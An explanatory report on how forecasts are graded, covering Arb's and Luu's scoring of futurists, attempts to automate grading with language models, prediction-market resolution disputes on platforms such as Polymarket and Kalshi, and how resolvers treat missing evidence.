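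Arb collected 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of the three men's nonfiction, and ignored their stories. Its graders gave each prediction 0 for unambiguously wrong, 1 for ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 for unambiguously right. They also rated difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend to go on. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so before grading them Arb generally assumed the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

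Karnofsky looked at predictions made at least 30 years ahead and left the middle grade out of his percentages. The last three columns of the table show the success rate if a middle grade earns no credit, half credit or full credit.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's rate | No credit | Half credit | Full credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 45% | 56% |
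| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 47% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 34% | 39% |

Dropping the middle grades amounts to assuming that they would have split between right and wrong in the same proportion as the rest. This changes accuracy moderately over all the predictions, but much more in the small group that met Karnofsky's strictest criteria (a claim about technology, a difficulty of 4 or 5 and a definite date). In that group, Asimov had five right, one wrong and four in the middle, which is 83% if the four are dropped and 50% if they count as misses.

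Karnofsky called the overall record "fine". He found Asimov quite impressive, Clarke fairly solid and Heinlein poor. He argued that the three had been guessing casually, without giving probabilities or weighing evidence, and that if such guesses about the distant future come true nearly half the time, more careful forecasts about AI deserve to be taken seriously. He admitted that he had no numerical benchmark for "fine" and that others might see the record differently, and linked to the full set of predictions so that they could check.

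### Luu's objection

The software engineer Dan Luu disagreed. He had graded a group of futurists on their predictions as written, and the best of them got 10% right among the predictions specific enough to score. In his view, Karnofsky had "rounded up". Luu would count near misses as misses and leave out only the ambiguous cases. He also thought Arb's graders had been too generous in the first place. They had marked as "unambiguously right" a passage made up largely of questions about whether computers would spoil professional sport, and another about something that "may well" happen. Luu would not have scored either, because no outcome could have made them false.

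Luu's broader complaint is that lenient grading rewards vagueness. Suppose two forecasters hold the same ten beliefs about the future. The first publishes exact thresholds and dates, gets three right and narrowly misses four. The second publishes only the general direction, and a lenient judge marks those same seven as correct. The first scores 30% and the second 70%, even though the second told readers less. Luu observes that many futurists make vague predictions and then claim credit for anything that resembles them. Arb had noted that the writers' predictions were usually very vague, so Luu objected when Karnofsky used their success rates to support his own, more precise forecasts.

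Karnofsky's difficulty ratings partly answer the objection. If the writers had succeeded only by making safe, vague predictions, their success rates should fall sharply on the predictions rated 4 or 5. Heinlein's did, with 1 right and 16 wrong, but Asimov had 10 right and 11 wrong, slightly better than his overall rate. However, a rating of how surprising a prediction was doesn't measure how many outcomes would have satisfied it, and the graders already knew what had happened when they assigned the ratings.

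Some people defend Kurzweil similarly, saying that anyone who makes bold predictions deserves some leniency. Luu would agree if the correct predictions were as bold as the wrong ones. He graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia and found 4 correct out of 59, or 7 out of 62 if he included some doubtful ones. The correct predictions tended to be dull, such as the continued use of cochlear implants, which were already spreading slowly when Kurzweil wrote.

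The two also disagreed about a follow-up in which Armstrong's volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. According to Luu, Karnofsky took the results to mean that 12% of the predictions were true, when 12% was the share of individual ratings that were "true". Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, and only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true". Luu is right that the two figures measure different things. But averaging is also biased, because a few dissenting ratings are enough to pull any prediction towards the middle of the scale. It also lowered the share rated plainly "false", from 52% of the ratings to about 30% of the predictions (32 of 105).

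Strict grading can fail to credit good foresight, as Luu's own review shows. He greatly admired the memos in which Microsoft's leaders described the future of the internet in the 1990s, but he gave them no percentage because they contained no timelines. He gave the programmer Steve Yegge 4.5 out of 9 when grading his exact words, and 7 or 8 when giving credit for getting the direction right. Someone who saw only the first score would underrate Yegge, whose general picture Luu considered quite accurate. Luu accepts that scoring vague predictions and near misses can be worthwhile, but he objects to comparing the results with scores that someone else produced under stricter rules, and he seems clearly right about that.

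Luu doesn't always read predictions literally. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019, computers able to make their own art would emerge in all fields of the arts. Luu marked this wrong because the reality was nowhere near the spirit of the prediction, though he allowed that it was arguably true in a technical sense. Kurzweil, by contrast, defended a forecast by appealing to its literal wording.

The surrounding text can also make a prediction harder to fulfill. In 1949 Heinlein wrote that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. The first satellite went up eight years later, yet Arb's graders marked him wrong. The line follows a scene about a frail old aunt who retires to the Moon, so they took him to mean travel for ordinary people. A model given only the extracted sentence would have no reason to read it that way and would probably mark the prediction correct.

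Arb paid readers who found mistakes, and one of them challenged its grade for another of Heinlein's predictions, that a central electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked the prediction correct, partly because of autopilots. It changed the grade to "ambiguous", which the reader still thought was too generous.

### What a partial hit is worth

The State of AI Report avoids much of this trouble by making predictions that its authors can check within a year. Even so, 13 of the 69 they have graded were partial hits, which they define as predictions that were right in direction but failed a specific condition. For example, the event may have been smaller than predicted, or a different company may have brought about the trend.

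With 33 hits and 13 partial hits, the success rate is 48% if partial hits get no credit, 57% if they get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. Leaving the partial hits out, as Karnofsky did with Arb's middle grades, would give 33 out of 56, or 59%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates always equals the share of partial hits, here 19 percentage points. A reader who has the numbers of hits, partial hits and misses can work out the rate under any rule.

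The amount of credit given to partial hits can also change which set of predictions scores higher. The predictions from 2021 produced four hits and four misses, so they score 50% under every rule. Those from 2025, half of which were partial hits, score lower than that with no credit (20%) or half credit (45%) and higher with full credit (70%). A ranking of pundits would have the same weakness, and those with the vaguest predictions would probably gain most from generous credit.

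### Automating Arb's method

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, so repeating it for other authors would take a lot of work. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes an attempt by the organisation Sage to have OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 extract and grade the predictions instead. The test used a single newspaper article by Asimov, in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The models listed 15, and another model call matched 10 predictions across the two lists. The model and Arb gave the same grade, on a scale from 0 to 2, for 7 of those 10.

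Agreement in seven out of ten cases is promising, but it would be weak evidence even if the test had no flaws. The Bayesian calculation that FutureSearch used for its audit gives a 95% interval of about 39% to 89%. Two graders who assigned the three grades at random, in the proportions that Arb gave Asimov overall, would also agree about 36% of the time by chance.

A more serious problem is that Spicer used the comparison with Arb both to adjust the prompt and to test it. The model's grades were generally harsher than Arb's, so he changed the prompt a few times to bring them closer, then reported the agreement from a single run that he considered representative. Someone who tries several prompts and keeps the one that agrees best can get a high agreement rate even if none of the prompts is any good. Suppose that five prompts each have a 50% chance of matching Arb on any given prediction.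 Each prompt would have about a 17% chance of matching on at least 7 out of 10 predictions, but if their results were independent, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of the five did.

The adjustment also changes what agreement with Arb's graders means. If they were too generous, as Luu believes, then a prompt that imitates them better makes the model too generous as well. The pilot shows that changing the prompt can move a model's grades towards those of a particular group of people. To find out whether the model had learned how those people interpret predictions, Sage could choose the prompt using Asimov's predictions and then test it unchanged on Clarke's and Heinlein's.

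The extraction step may partly explain the model's initial harshness. Spicer had told the model to make each prediction as specific as possible, and its versions were generally less vague than Arb's. Adding a definite threshold to a loose remark gives it more ways to fail, so extraction may impose a literal reading before grading starts. Extraction was also unstable, with GPT-4o finding 6 to 17 predictions in the same article and o1 finding 12 to 17.

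A LessWrong post used Arb's scale to grade *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario of AI progress that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The human grader rated 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as totally correct. He had to create many of the 35 himself, because Kokotajlo had written a story rather than a list. For example, he turned "The hype is building" into a prediction that the hype would be building in 2022. He listed the claim that the hype would begin to fade in 2024 among the worst misses, but one reader thought it was completely right.

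He then gave the predictions for 2022 and 2023 to OpenAI's o3-mini, without web search. Its correctness grades differed from his by 0.75 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. For those two years he had given 12 predictions full marks, 5 the middle grade and 2 zero. Giving all 19 full marks would have differed from his grades by only about 0.47 points on average. Some of the model's errors probably came from missing facts, which a search tool could have supplied. It also assigned one prediction to 2030 and then resolved it, although that year was still in the future.

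### Testing strict and lenient instructions

Spicer's adjustments suggest that a prompt can make a model more or less charitable, but he made them to match a target, not to measure the effect. Measuring it would require an experiment that varies only the reading, charitable or literal.

Researchers could take 100 vague predictions and 100 precise ones, all with dates that have passed. For each, they would prepare a fixed file containing the relevant evidence and the prediction's original paragraph, so that differences in web search results couldn't affect the verdicts. The same model would grade every prediction several times when told to read literally, when told to read charitably, and when given no instruction on how to read. Two groups of people would grade the same files, one literally and one charitably.

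The main result would be how often the verdict changes between the literal and the charitable instruction. Some verdicts would change even under the same instruction, since two identically instructed agents in FutureSearch's study disagreed on about one question in twenty. If the verdict changed for 30 of 100 vague predictions, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points, so a 5% rate of random disagreement could not explain the result.

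Two additions would make the results easier to interpret. The model could list the acceptable readings before it sees the evidence, so that it couldn't choose a reading to fit the outcome. The researchers could also include reversed versions of some predictions, such as "computers will not be commonly embedded in clothing", and grade them in separate runs. If the model accepted both a prediction and its reverse, that would show a bias toward agreeing with whatever claim it was given.

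If the model's verdicts without any instruction were close to the literal group's, track records graded by models would look worse than those graded by charitable people, even if the forecasters were equally good. If the two instructions produced nearly the same verdicts on vague claims, telling a model to be "extremely literal" would make little difference, and graders would have to write resolution criteria for each old prediction before asking a model about it.

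## What disputes on forecasting platforms show

Prediction markets have written rules before anyone bets, but traders still dispute how the markets are resolved. These disputes show which situations the rules don't settle, and they give researchers difficult cases with official answers. In a test on 259 disputed markets, the best language models matched the official answer about 90% of the time, although many of the disputes were probably easy and some of the official answers were doubtful.

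### How four platforms settle a question

Polymarket leaves its verdicts to UMA. Once an event seems to have happened, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750, which they lose if the proposal is wrong or premature. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone then has two hours to object by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the proposal becomes final. A first objection starts a second round of proposals. If someone objects again, the two sides have 24 to 48 hours to present evidence in UMA's chatrooms, and then the holders of UMA's digital token vote.

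Votes stay hidden until a later stage, and voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners. In August 2025 UMA approved a new contract under which only selected accounts may propose outcomes, though anyone may still object to a proposal. The Block's *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties* (2025) put the initial number of these accounts at 37.

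At Kalshi, a staff member decides whether events meet the criteria, and customers who dispute a decision complain to the company that made it. Metaculus also relies on its staff, but its forecasters have no money at stake and usually object by asking the administrators to reconsider. On Manifold, where people bet play money, the person who wrote a question normally resolves it, even if they have bet on it. Traders who object can appeal to the site's moderators.

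The platforms also treat faulty questions differently. Metaculus annuls them, and has annulled about 8% of its questions. Manifold can cancel a market and return the bets. Polymarket's contracts can resolve only to "yes", "no" or an even split, and in a split a trader who paid 90 cents for a "yes" contract gets only 50 cents back. Platforms can therefore reach different verdicts on the same event. In February 2026, according to Fortune's *Polymarket* news page, Kalshi called a Super Bowl appearance by the rapper Cardi B ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out.

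### How many verdicts traders dispute

Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals (1.0%) on Polymarket through November 2025. Kota gives a rate of about 1.5% for UMA's proposals in general. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) counted by market instead and found disputes in 1,634 of 529,408 markets (0.31%). This rate is lower because many of the markets had not yet received a proposal or belong to a later period of rapid growth. More than 1,150 markets went to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis that Chepkova (2026) summarizes in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*.

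Most disputes are not about what the rules mean. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, examined 3,323 UMA votes and found that 54% ended in "too early", 25% in "yes" and 19% in "no". In many of these cases, somebody had proposed an outcome before the match ended or the deadline passed.

A verdict can be wrong even if nobody disputes it. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute* mentions a baseball market that paid out on the wrong team. UMA blamed a technical glitch and the lack of objections, and promised refunds.

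### Word meaning: Zelensky's suit

In 2025, traders on Polymarket bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in public in a suit between 22 May and 30 June. Trading exceeded $200 million. Zelensky had vowed not to wear a suit until the war was over, but in June he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces were not a matching set.

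The rules relied on how the media described his clothes. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* recounts that most news organizations had declined to call an earlier jacket of his a suit, and UMA's voters had ruled that it wasn't one. Then some outlets began using the word. The precedent supported "no" while a growing number of articles supported "yes", and the voters switched sides several times before settling on "no".

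Everyone in this dispute had seen the photographs, so more research could not have resolved it. A menswear writer told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one. The judge has to choose between those two meanings, and instructing a model to read the contract literally doesn't tell it which to prefer.

*Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* (Dina, 2026) describes another dispute, over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" peace deal that a contract required.

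### Evidence: the raid on Venezuela

A Polymarket contract on whether the United States would invade Venezuela defined an invasion as "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela". On 3 January 2026 American forces bombed the country and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. The US government then announced that it would "run the country", but later retreated from this claim.

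Traders agreed on most of these events but not on what they showed about American intentions. The announcement was evidence for "yes", since a government that plans to run a country presumably intends to control some of it. But the troops came to seize one man and didn't try to hold territory, which was evidence for "no". The market resolved "no". The definition had replaced a vague word with a test of intent, but it didn't specify whether official statements or military conduct should count for more.

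Naming one source in the contract avoids that argument but makes the verdict depend on the source being right. Another Polymarket contract, on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, relied on maps by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. A few hours before the market resolved, the map showed the town under Russian control. According to Astral Codex Ten, this was false. The institute later called the update unapproved, but the market had already resolved "yes". A model with instructions like those FutureSearch gave its agents, which put the written criteria above everything else, would probably also have returned "yes".

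### Timing: Strategy's bitcoin sale

Polymarket users bet on whether Strategy, a company formerly called MicroStrategy and known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The company sold some in May but disclosed the sale only after the deadline.

One trader argued that ordinary users would take "sells any Bitcoin by May 31" to refer to when the sale happened, regardless of when the public learned of it. On the other reading, a market with a deadline must resolve on what was publicly known by then, and no sale was publicly known at the end of May. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that the token holders chose "no" with 98.6% of the voting power. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* reports that versions of the contract with deadlines of 30 June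 and 31 December resolved "yes", so the dispute was only about the date.

The 98.6% figure makes the vote look more independent than it was. A trader who said he had lost $500,000 complained that Polymarket had changed the rules in a way that dictated the result, and that voters had to follow them. Polymarket says it issues clarifications only in rare cases, and they affect few markets, but Nechepurenko found 1,549 by question creators, almost as many as there were disputes. A resolver that reads only the original contract could therefore apply outdated rules. One proposed remedy is to lock an AI judge into the contract before trading begins.

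Researchers who study market prices have a similar problem with dates. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) dates each event by the first web report that satisfies the market's rule, because the official resolution follows after a delay that depends on UMA's process. That method would date Strategy's sale after May. A model resolving the same question in July would find both the sale date and the disclosure date, and would have to select the one that counted under the market's rule.

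The choice is easier for someone grading a pundit. If a commentator had predicted that Strategy would sell bitcoin by the end of May, few people would mark the prediction wrong just because the company didn't announce the sale until June. Copying Polymarket's "no" into the commentator's record would be a mistake, even if "no" was the right way to settle the contract.

A dispute on Kalshi involved both timing and evidence. The contract on the 2025 Oscars audience was to resolve when a major news source published viewing figures. The New York Times published a figure within minutes of the broadcast, without calling it preliminary, and reported a higher one the next day. Kalshi kept the first figure. A model searching a week later would probably find the second figure, which would give the wrong answer by Kalshi's reading of the rules.

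### Voters with bets on the outcome

UMA's voters have a financial reason to vote with the majority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by guessing what others will choose. The system works well when the truth is obvious, because each voter expects the others to vote for it. If the truth is unclear, voters may look to Polymarket's statements or to the largest token holders.

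A market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April 2025 resolved "yes", although Liu and colleagues say that no qualifying agreement existed. According to Astral Codex Ten, holders of "yes" contracts pushed for that verdict while Polymarket's staff were away. An employee arrived with two minutes left and recommended "no". When the vote was clearly going the other way, Polymarket switched its recommendation to "yes", and the final vote was 99% in favor. A near-unanimous vote may therefore mean only that voters could see which side was winning.

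A few large holders have much of the voting power. *SoK* found that the five largest wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 had more than the 65% needed to pass a verdict. Many voters also trade on Polymarket. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts and found at least one voter with money on the outcome in roughly one in five disputes.

These figures don't show how many verdicts were wrong. A voter with a small bet may not affect the result, and traders may know a market's rules better than anyone else. One prominent voter, who admitted to voting on markets he had bet on, told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". But the largest markets are poorly protected against someone determined to cheat. Liu and colleagues compared the money at stake in 3,029 disputed markets with the value of the tokens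 that voters had committed. In 24 of those markets, the possible gain from a false verdict exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

Polymarket has sometimes disagreed with UMA. In 2024 UMA's voters decided that Barron Trump had not been involved in launching a cryptocurrency called DJT, and DL News' *Polymarket slams vote on Barron Trump, DJT token* reports that the company questioned the result. A researcher who tests a model against UMA's verdicts is therefore relying on answers that even the platform doesn't always accept.

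### Models on 259 disputed markets

Wen and colleagues used those verdicts to test whether language models could do the voters' job. In October 2025 they collected Polymarket's records and found 558 disputed markets, of which 259 had reached a final outcome. They gave five models access to web search and asked them to resolve each market under Polymarket's rules. Each model answered three times, and they took the majority answer as its verdict.

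The last column gives the results of a separate test, described below, in which four of the models tried to predict which markets would be disputed.

| Model | Matched the official outcome | Same answer in all three runs | Accuracy in predicting disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 (89.58%) | 87.64% | 54.10% |
| Qwen Max | 231 (89.19%) | 96.14% | 47.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 (88.03%) | 95.75% | 57.01% |
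| GPT-4o | 203 (78.38%) | 64.09% | 39.98% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 185 (71.43%) | 86.10% | Not tested |

The top three models differ by only four markets, too few to rank them. The two GPT-4o models did clearly worse, and all five are old by the standards of late 2026.

A model that always gives the same answer may still be wrong. The search version of GPT-4o was much more consistent than the ordinary version but matched fewer outcomes. Qwen Max's answers differed from the official outcome on 28 markets, and they varied on only 10 of the 259. So on at least 18 markets it gave the same non-matching answer all three times, and asking again would probably not have helped.

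Wen and colleagues conclude that models can approximate the token holders' decisions, but many of the official outcomes may not have come from a vote. They describe a typical history of one proposal, one dispute, a second proposal and then a resolution. Under Polymarket's rules, such a market resolves on the second proposal because nobody challenged it. In Nechepurenko's data, 1,403 of the 1,582 disputes on Polymarket's newer contracts led to a new round of proposals.

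Many of the 259 markets were probably also easy to judge by the time they resolved. For example, a market counts as disputed if someone proposes the winner of a match at half-time, but any competent judge can resolve it after the final whistle. If half the markets were like this and a model matched the outcome on 98% of them, an overall rate of 89.6% would mean that it matched only about 81% of the rest, which would include the disputes about suits and invasions.

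Errors by UMA complicate the comparison further. Suppose a model is right on 92% of markets and UMA on 95%, each market has two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.92 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.878

The model's measured accuracy would be 87.8%, about four points too low. If instead the model and the voters tended to make the same mistakes, for example because both relied on the same misleading articles, the measured accuracy could be too high.

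Models could also have found the official answer online. Wen and colleagues told the models to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but they don't describe any filter that enforced this. The press widely covered the ruling on Zelensky's suit, so a search for the facts could easily return an article about it. A model that read such an article might repeat UMA's answer without interpreting the contract.

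Wen and colleagues also do not report how many of the 259 markets resolved "yes", so the baseline, the score of a program that always gives the more common answer, is unknown. As a rough substitute, about 57% of the votes in Liu and colleagues' data that ended in "yes" or "no" were "yes". The true baseline could be higher, because markets that voters judged "too early" received their final answers later, and those answers could be mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The models that scored in the high eighties almost certainly beat the baseline, but the 71% scored by GPT-4o's search version may be less impressive than it appears.

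A better test would use only markets where both proposals drew a challenge. Researchers could give each model the rules and documents that were available when the vote began, then compare its verdict with those of several people who had no bets and didn't know the result. Where those people disagreed, as they probably would about the suit, researchers could check whether the model recognized that both readings were reasonable. Liu and colleagues exclude ambiguous markets from their own voting scheme for a related reason. The scheme penalizes voters for wrong answers, which makes no sense if there is no single right answer.

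### Predicting disputes from the rules

If a model could recognize wording likely to cause a dispute, platforms could rewrite the question before anyone bet on it. Wen and colleagues tested this on 549 markets that traders later disputed and 549 that they didn't. Each model saw only the rules, the dates and 12 examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, classifying 57% of the markets correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 34% of the disputed markets. The researchers concluded that disputes depend mostly on later events, such as conflicting reports, and little on how clear the rules are.

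Their own results cast doubt on that conclusion. GPT-4o was right only 40% of the time, and with 1,098 markets, random guessing would almost never do so badly. Reversing its answers would have given 60% accuracy, better than Claude's. The rules therefore contained some information about future disputes, but GPT-4o interpreted it wrongly, possibly because it treated long, detailed rules as a sign that a dispute was unlikely.

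*What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* supports this explanation. In the study, each additional school grade of reading difficulty in a market's rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. The paper suggests that rule writers add clauses about special cases when they expect trouble, so complicated rules are often a sign that a question is likely to be disputed. Its statistical model, which used the text available at launch, gave a disputed market a higher risk score than an undisputed one 78% of the time.

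That still isn't enough to pick out individual disputes, because they are so rare. A warning system of about this quality might flag 70% of the markets that traders later dispute and 28% of the others. Among 100,000 markets, about 310 would end in a dispute. The system would flag about 217 of those, along with nearly 28,000 others, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged markets would be disputed.

A system with the same error rates would be much more useful for screening pundits' remarks, where disagreement is common. If careful readers would disagree about 30% of the remarks, they would disagree about roughly half of those the system flagged. But nobody has shown that a system trained on contracts would work as well on pundits' remarks, which lack the written rules whose complexity was the best clue.

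## Finding evidence, and showing that something did not happen

A resolver can usually justify a "yes" with one reliable report of the event. A "no" is harder to justify, because journalists rarely write about things that didn't happen. The resolver often searches, finds no report and concludes that the event never took place. This works for an invasion, which would be widely reported, but not for the addition of a few names to a sanctions list, which might get no coverage. Several of the wrong verdicts that researchers have described come from treating a lack of reports as equally strong evidence in both kinds of case.

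### How a resolver searches

A search can fail because the resolver writes a poor query, the search engine returns the wrong page, the software passes the wrong part of the page to the model, or the model misreads it. Kota ran one search per question, with the fixed phrase "What is the result of this question" added before the question, and then showed the models highlights from the pages found. FutureSearch's agents could open pages and try a new query when the first one failed.

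Whether a search finds enough evidence depends heavily on the query. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of searching for evidence on the same 20 real-world claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for 6 of them, while questions generated by a model found it for 9 and questions written by human annotators for 16. A long list of queries found it for 19, but some of those queries drew on the correct answers, which a resolver wouldn't have.

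Some information can't be found with any query. Bosse and colleagues found that most agents they had tried couldn't fill in forms, load data that appears only after a click, or reliably extract figures from long PDFs. They named one exception, Operator, an OpenAI agent that clicks and types in a web browser. The other agents still did well on most questions because most facts appear in more than one place, but these agents sometimes misread secondary sources.

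### What silence is worth

Silence counts against an event only as far as someone would have reported the event and the search would have found the report. Call the chance of both the detection probability, *d*. If we ignore false reports for now, a search always comes back empty when the event didn't happen. When the event did happen, the search comes back empty with probability 1 − *d*. The likelihood ratio compares the two:

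P(no report | no event) / P(no report | event) = 1 / (1 − *d*)

To update on an empty search, a judge multiplies the odds that the event didn't happen by this ratio.

Bosse and colleagues give a US attack on Greenland as an example of an event that everyone would hear about, and a tender for extending Blue-Raman, an undersea cable, to East Africa as an example of an obscure one. Suppose *d* is 99.9% for the attack and 30% for the tender, which makes the ratios 1,000 and about 1.4. To isolate the effect of the search, suppose also that a judge starts by giving each event a 30% chance of having happened, although the starting chance for an attack on Greenland should be far lower.

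| Event | Detection probability | Likelihood ratio | Chance it happened, before search | Chance it happened, after empty search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Greenland | 99.9% | 1,000 | 30% | 0.04% |
| Cable tender | 30% | 1.4 | 30% | 23% |

The empty search almost rules out the attack but hardly changes the probability of the tender. A resolver that must answer "yes" or "no" would answer "no" to both, and would be wrong on nearly a quarter of questions like the one about the tender.

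If better queries raised *d* from 30% to 80%, as the annotators' questions did for the 20 claims, an empty search would lower the chance of the tender to about 8%. Repeating the same query adds almost no evidence, because it will probably miss the same page again. Three agents that search in similar ways and all find nothing may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

### Questions that resolvers got wrong

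The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes a list of people and organizations under sanctions. In one question, FutureSearch asked whether OFAC would add at least five Venezuela-related names under either of two executive orders between 15 October and 31 December 2025. The Gemini 3 Pro agents got this wrong because they took a lack of Google results about such additions to mean that there had been none. The additions are recorded in a public database, but the agents struggled to use it, and few journalists would count the names by executive order.

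Another question was whether the US Department of Transportation would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety grant program on its awards pages during the same period. Gemini 3 Pro checked the current website, saw a "last updated" date within the period and gave its verdict. That date shows when someone last edited the page, but not what it listed before then. Opus 4.5 did better because, depending on the prompt, it either found copies from the right period in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, or concluded that it couldn't verify the answer.

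Kota's models couldn't search for more evidence, because they all worked from the same fixed set of documents for each question. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host the comedy show Saturday Night Live during its 51st season, which he did. The ten documents named other hosts, but they either predated the announcement about Powell or didn't mention him. All three models answered "no" and pointed out that several credible lists left him out. But even a credible list could not have included him before the announcement, so his absence from it was not evidence that he wouldn't host. A search for Powell's name and the show would probably have settled the question.

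The models made a similar mistake about the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' share prices. The question was whether it would rise above 6,699.99 between 19 March 2025 and 1 January 2026, and it did. All ten documents were forecasts from 2023 and 2024. The models correctly reasoned that a forecast can't show that the index reached a level, but then concluded that it hadn't. Documents from those years couldn't have reported a 2025 price, so *d* was zero, the likelihood ratio was 1, and the search results were not evidence either way.

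The S&P 500 is among the most widely reported numbers in the world, so a judge that considers only whether news about it would normally be reported would give far too much weight to the absence of a report. The judge also has to check whether the documents could have contained the answer. UMA's bot avoids this problem for asset prices by fetching them from a data service.

Sometimes the models required an explicit report of something they could have looked up or inferred. One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the US health program for people on low incomes. The documents put the cuts in the House bill at about $625 billion and said that the Senate version would add more than $200 billion. The correct answer was "yes". All three models identified these cuts but answered "no" because no document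 confirmed that a bill had become law.

A model can also conclude that a source doesn't mention something when it has read only part of the source. Two models said that the sources on the lyrics of a Taylor Swift album didn't mention the word "star", although the word was in the lyrics. Kota suggests that the models may not have processed the full text. He chose all these cases as illustrations and doesn't report how many errors were of each kind, so the cases don't show how often resolvers draw the wrong conclusion from finding no mention of something.

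### When a resolver may say "no"

One remedy is to forbid the judge from treating a lack of evidence for a claim as proof that it is false. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia entries that language models have written from memory, tells its fact-checking model to mark a claim as refuted only if the evidence explicitly contradicts it, and as "insufficient" if the evidence doesn't mention it. According to the paper, a judge without this rule confuses unmentioned claims with refuted ones and overcounts false claims. The rule suits an encyclopedia, but a resolver that followed it could rarely reject a prediction that the US would attack Greenland, since few articles state that no attack took place.

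*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026) uses a less restrictive rule. Its prompt allows a model to answer "no" if the evidence is complete for the exact scope of the question, and otherwise requires "unknown". Evidence that is complete for a different period or collection doesn't count. For example, if Powell weren't on a full list of Saturday Night Live hosts compiled after the season's last episode, the model could answer "no" to whether he hosted that season. A list from the start of the season wouldn't be enough.

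A resolver could apply this rule by naming the source where a report would have appeared, then checking that it had read that source for the whole period. If it couldn't do both, it would abstain. For Greenland, the world's major news outlets would be complete enough.

Vague predictions are harder to check because the judge must first decide what kind of report would show that they came true. For example, Kurzweil predicted that computers would be commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry by 2009. If "commonly" means that most people own such a thing, the judge needs a survey of ownership. Failing to find one can be almost worthless as evidence against the prediction, because it's possible that nobody conducted one. If "commonly" means that such things are a familiar sight, advertisements and product reviews might be enough, and finding none can be strong evidence that the prediction failed.

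Treating a lack of reports as evidence that an event did not happen also favors forecasters who predict that things won't happen. Suppose a pundit predicts ten obscure regulatory changes and a rival predicts that none of them will happen. All ten happen, but the resolver finds reports of only three and marks the rest as "no". The pundit scores 30% and the rival 70%, when the correct scores are 100% and 0%.

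### What automated fact-checking adds

Research on automated fact-checking has tested the same steps on a larger scale. Vykopal, Hyben and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System Capable of Detecting and Retrieving Claims*, asked models to rate 1,000 social media posts in ten languages, of which 880 were false, 65 unverifiable and 55 true. Mistral Large had a macro-F1 score of 26.5 out of 100 without any evidence, and 63.1 when it was given existing fact-checks on similar claims.

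Macro-F1 averages a model's performance on each label, so the 55 true posts count as much as the 880 false ones. A program that called every post false would be right 88% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 31. Neither of the two models that Vykopal and colleagues tested without evidence reached 31.

The fact-checks came with ratings that nearly gave away the answer, so the improvement mainly shows that a model can match a post to a verdict someone else has already reached. A resolver gets similar help if it finds a prediction market's official ruling online, but most pundits' remarks have no such ruling. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested models on thousands of claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, and found that web search and reasoning weren't a reliable substitute for curated evidence.

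Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, measured how accurately a model checks claims when it has to find the evidence itself. They gave a small, 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 293 claims to check. In one test it searched only a small store of evidence selected by human annotators, and in the other it searched full collections, including 20.8 million passages from Wikipedia. The table shows its accuracy with a single search per claim.

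| Claims | Selected evidence | Full collection |
|---|---|---|
| FEVER (based on Wikipedia) | 81% | 62% |
| FEVER 2.0 (based on Wikipedia, written to be difficult) | 74% | 57% |
| AVeriTeC (real-world claims) | 65% | 36% |

The AVeriTeC result also reflects a change in evidence, from the annotators' written answers to raw web pages, and some pages the annotators had cited were missing from the collection. Two-thirds of these claims were false, so always answering "refuted" would have scored 66%, better than the model did even with the selected evidence.

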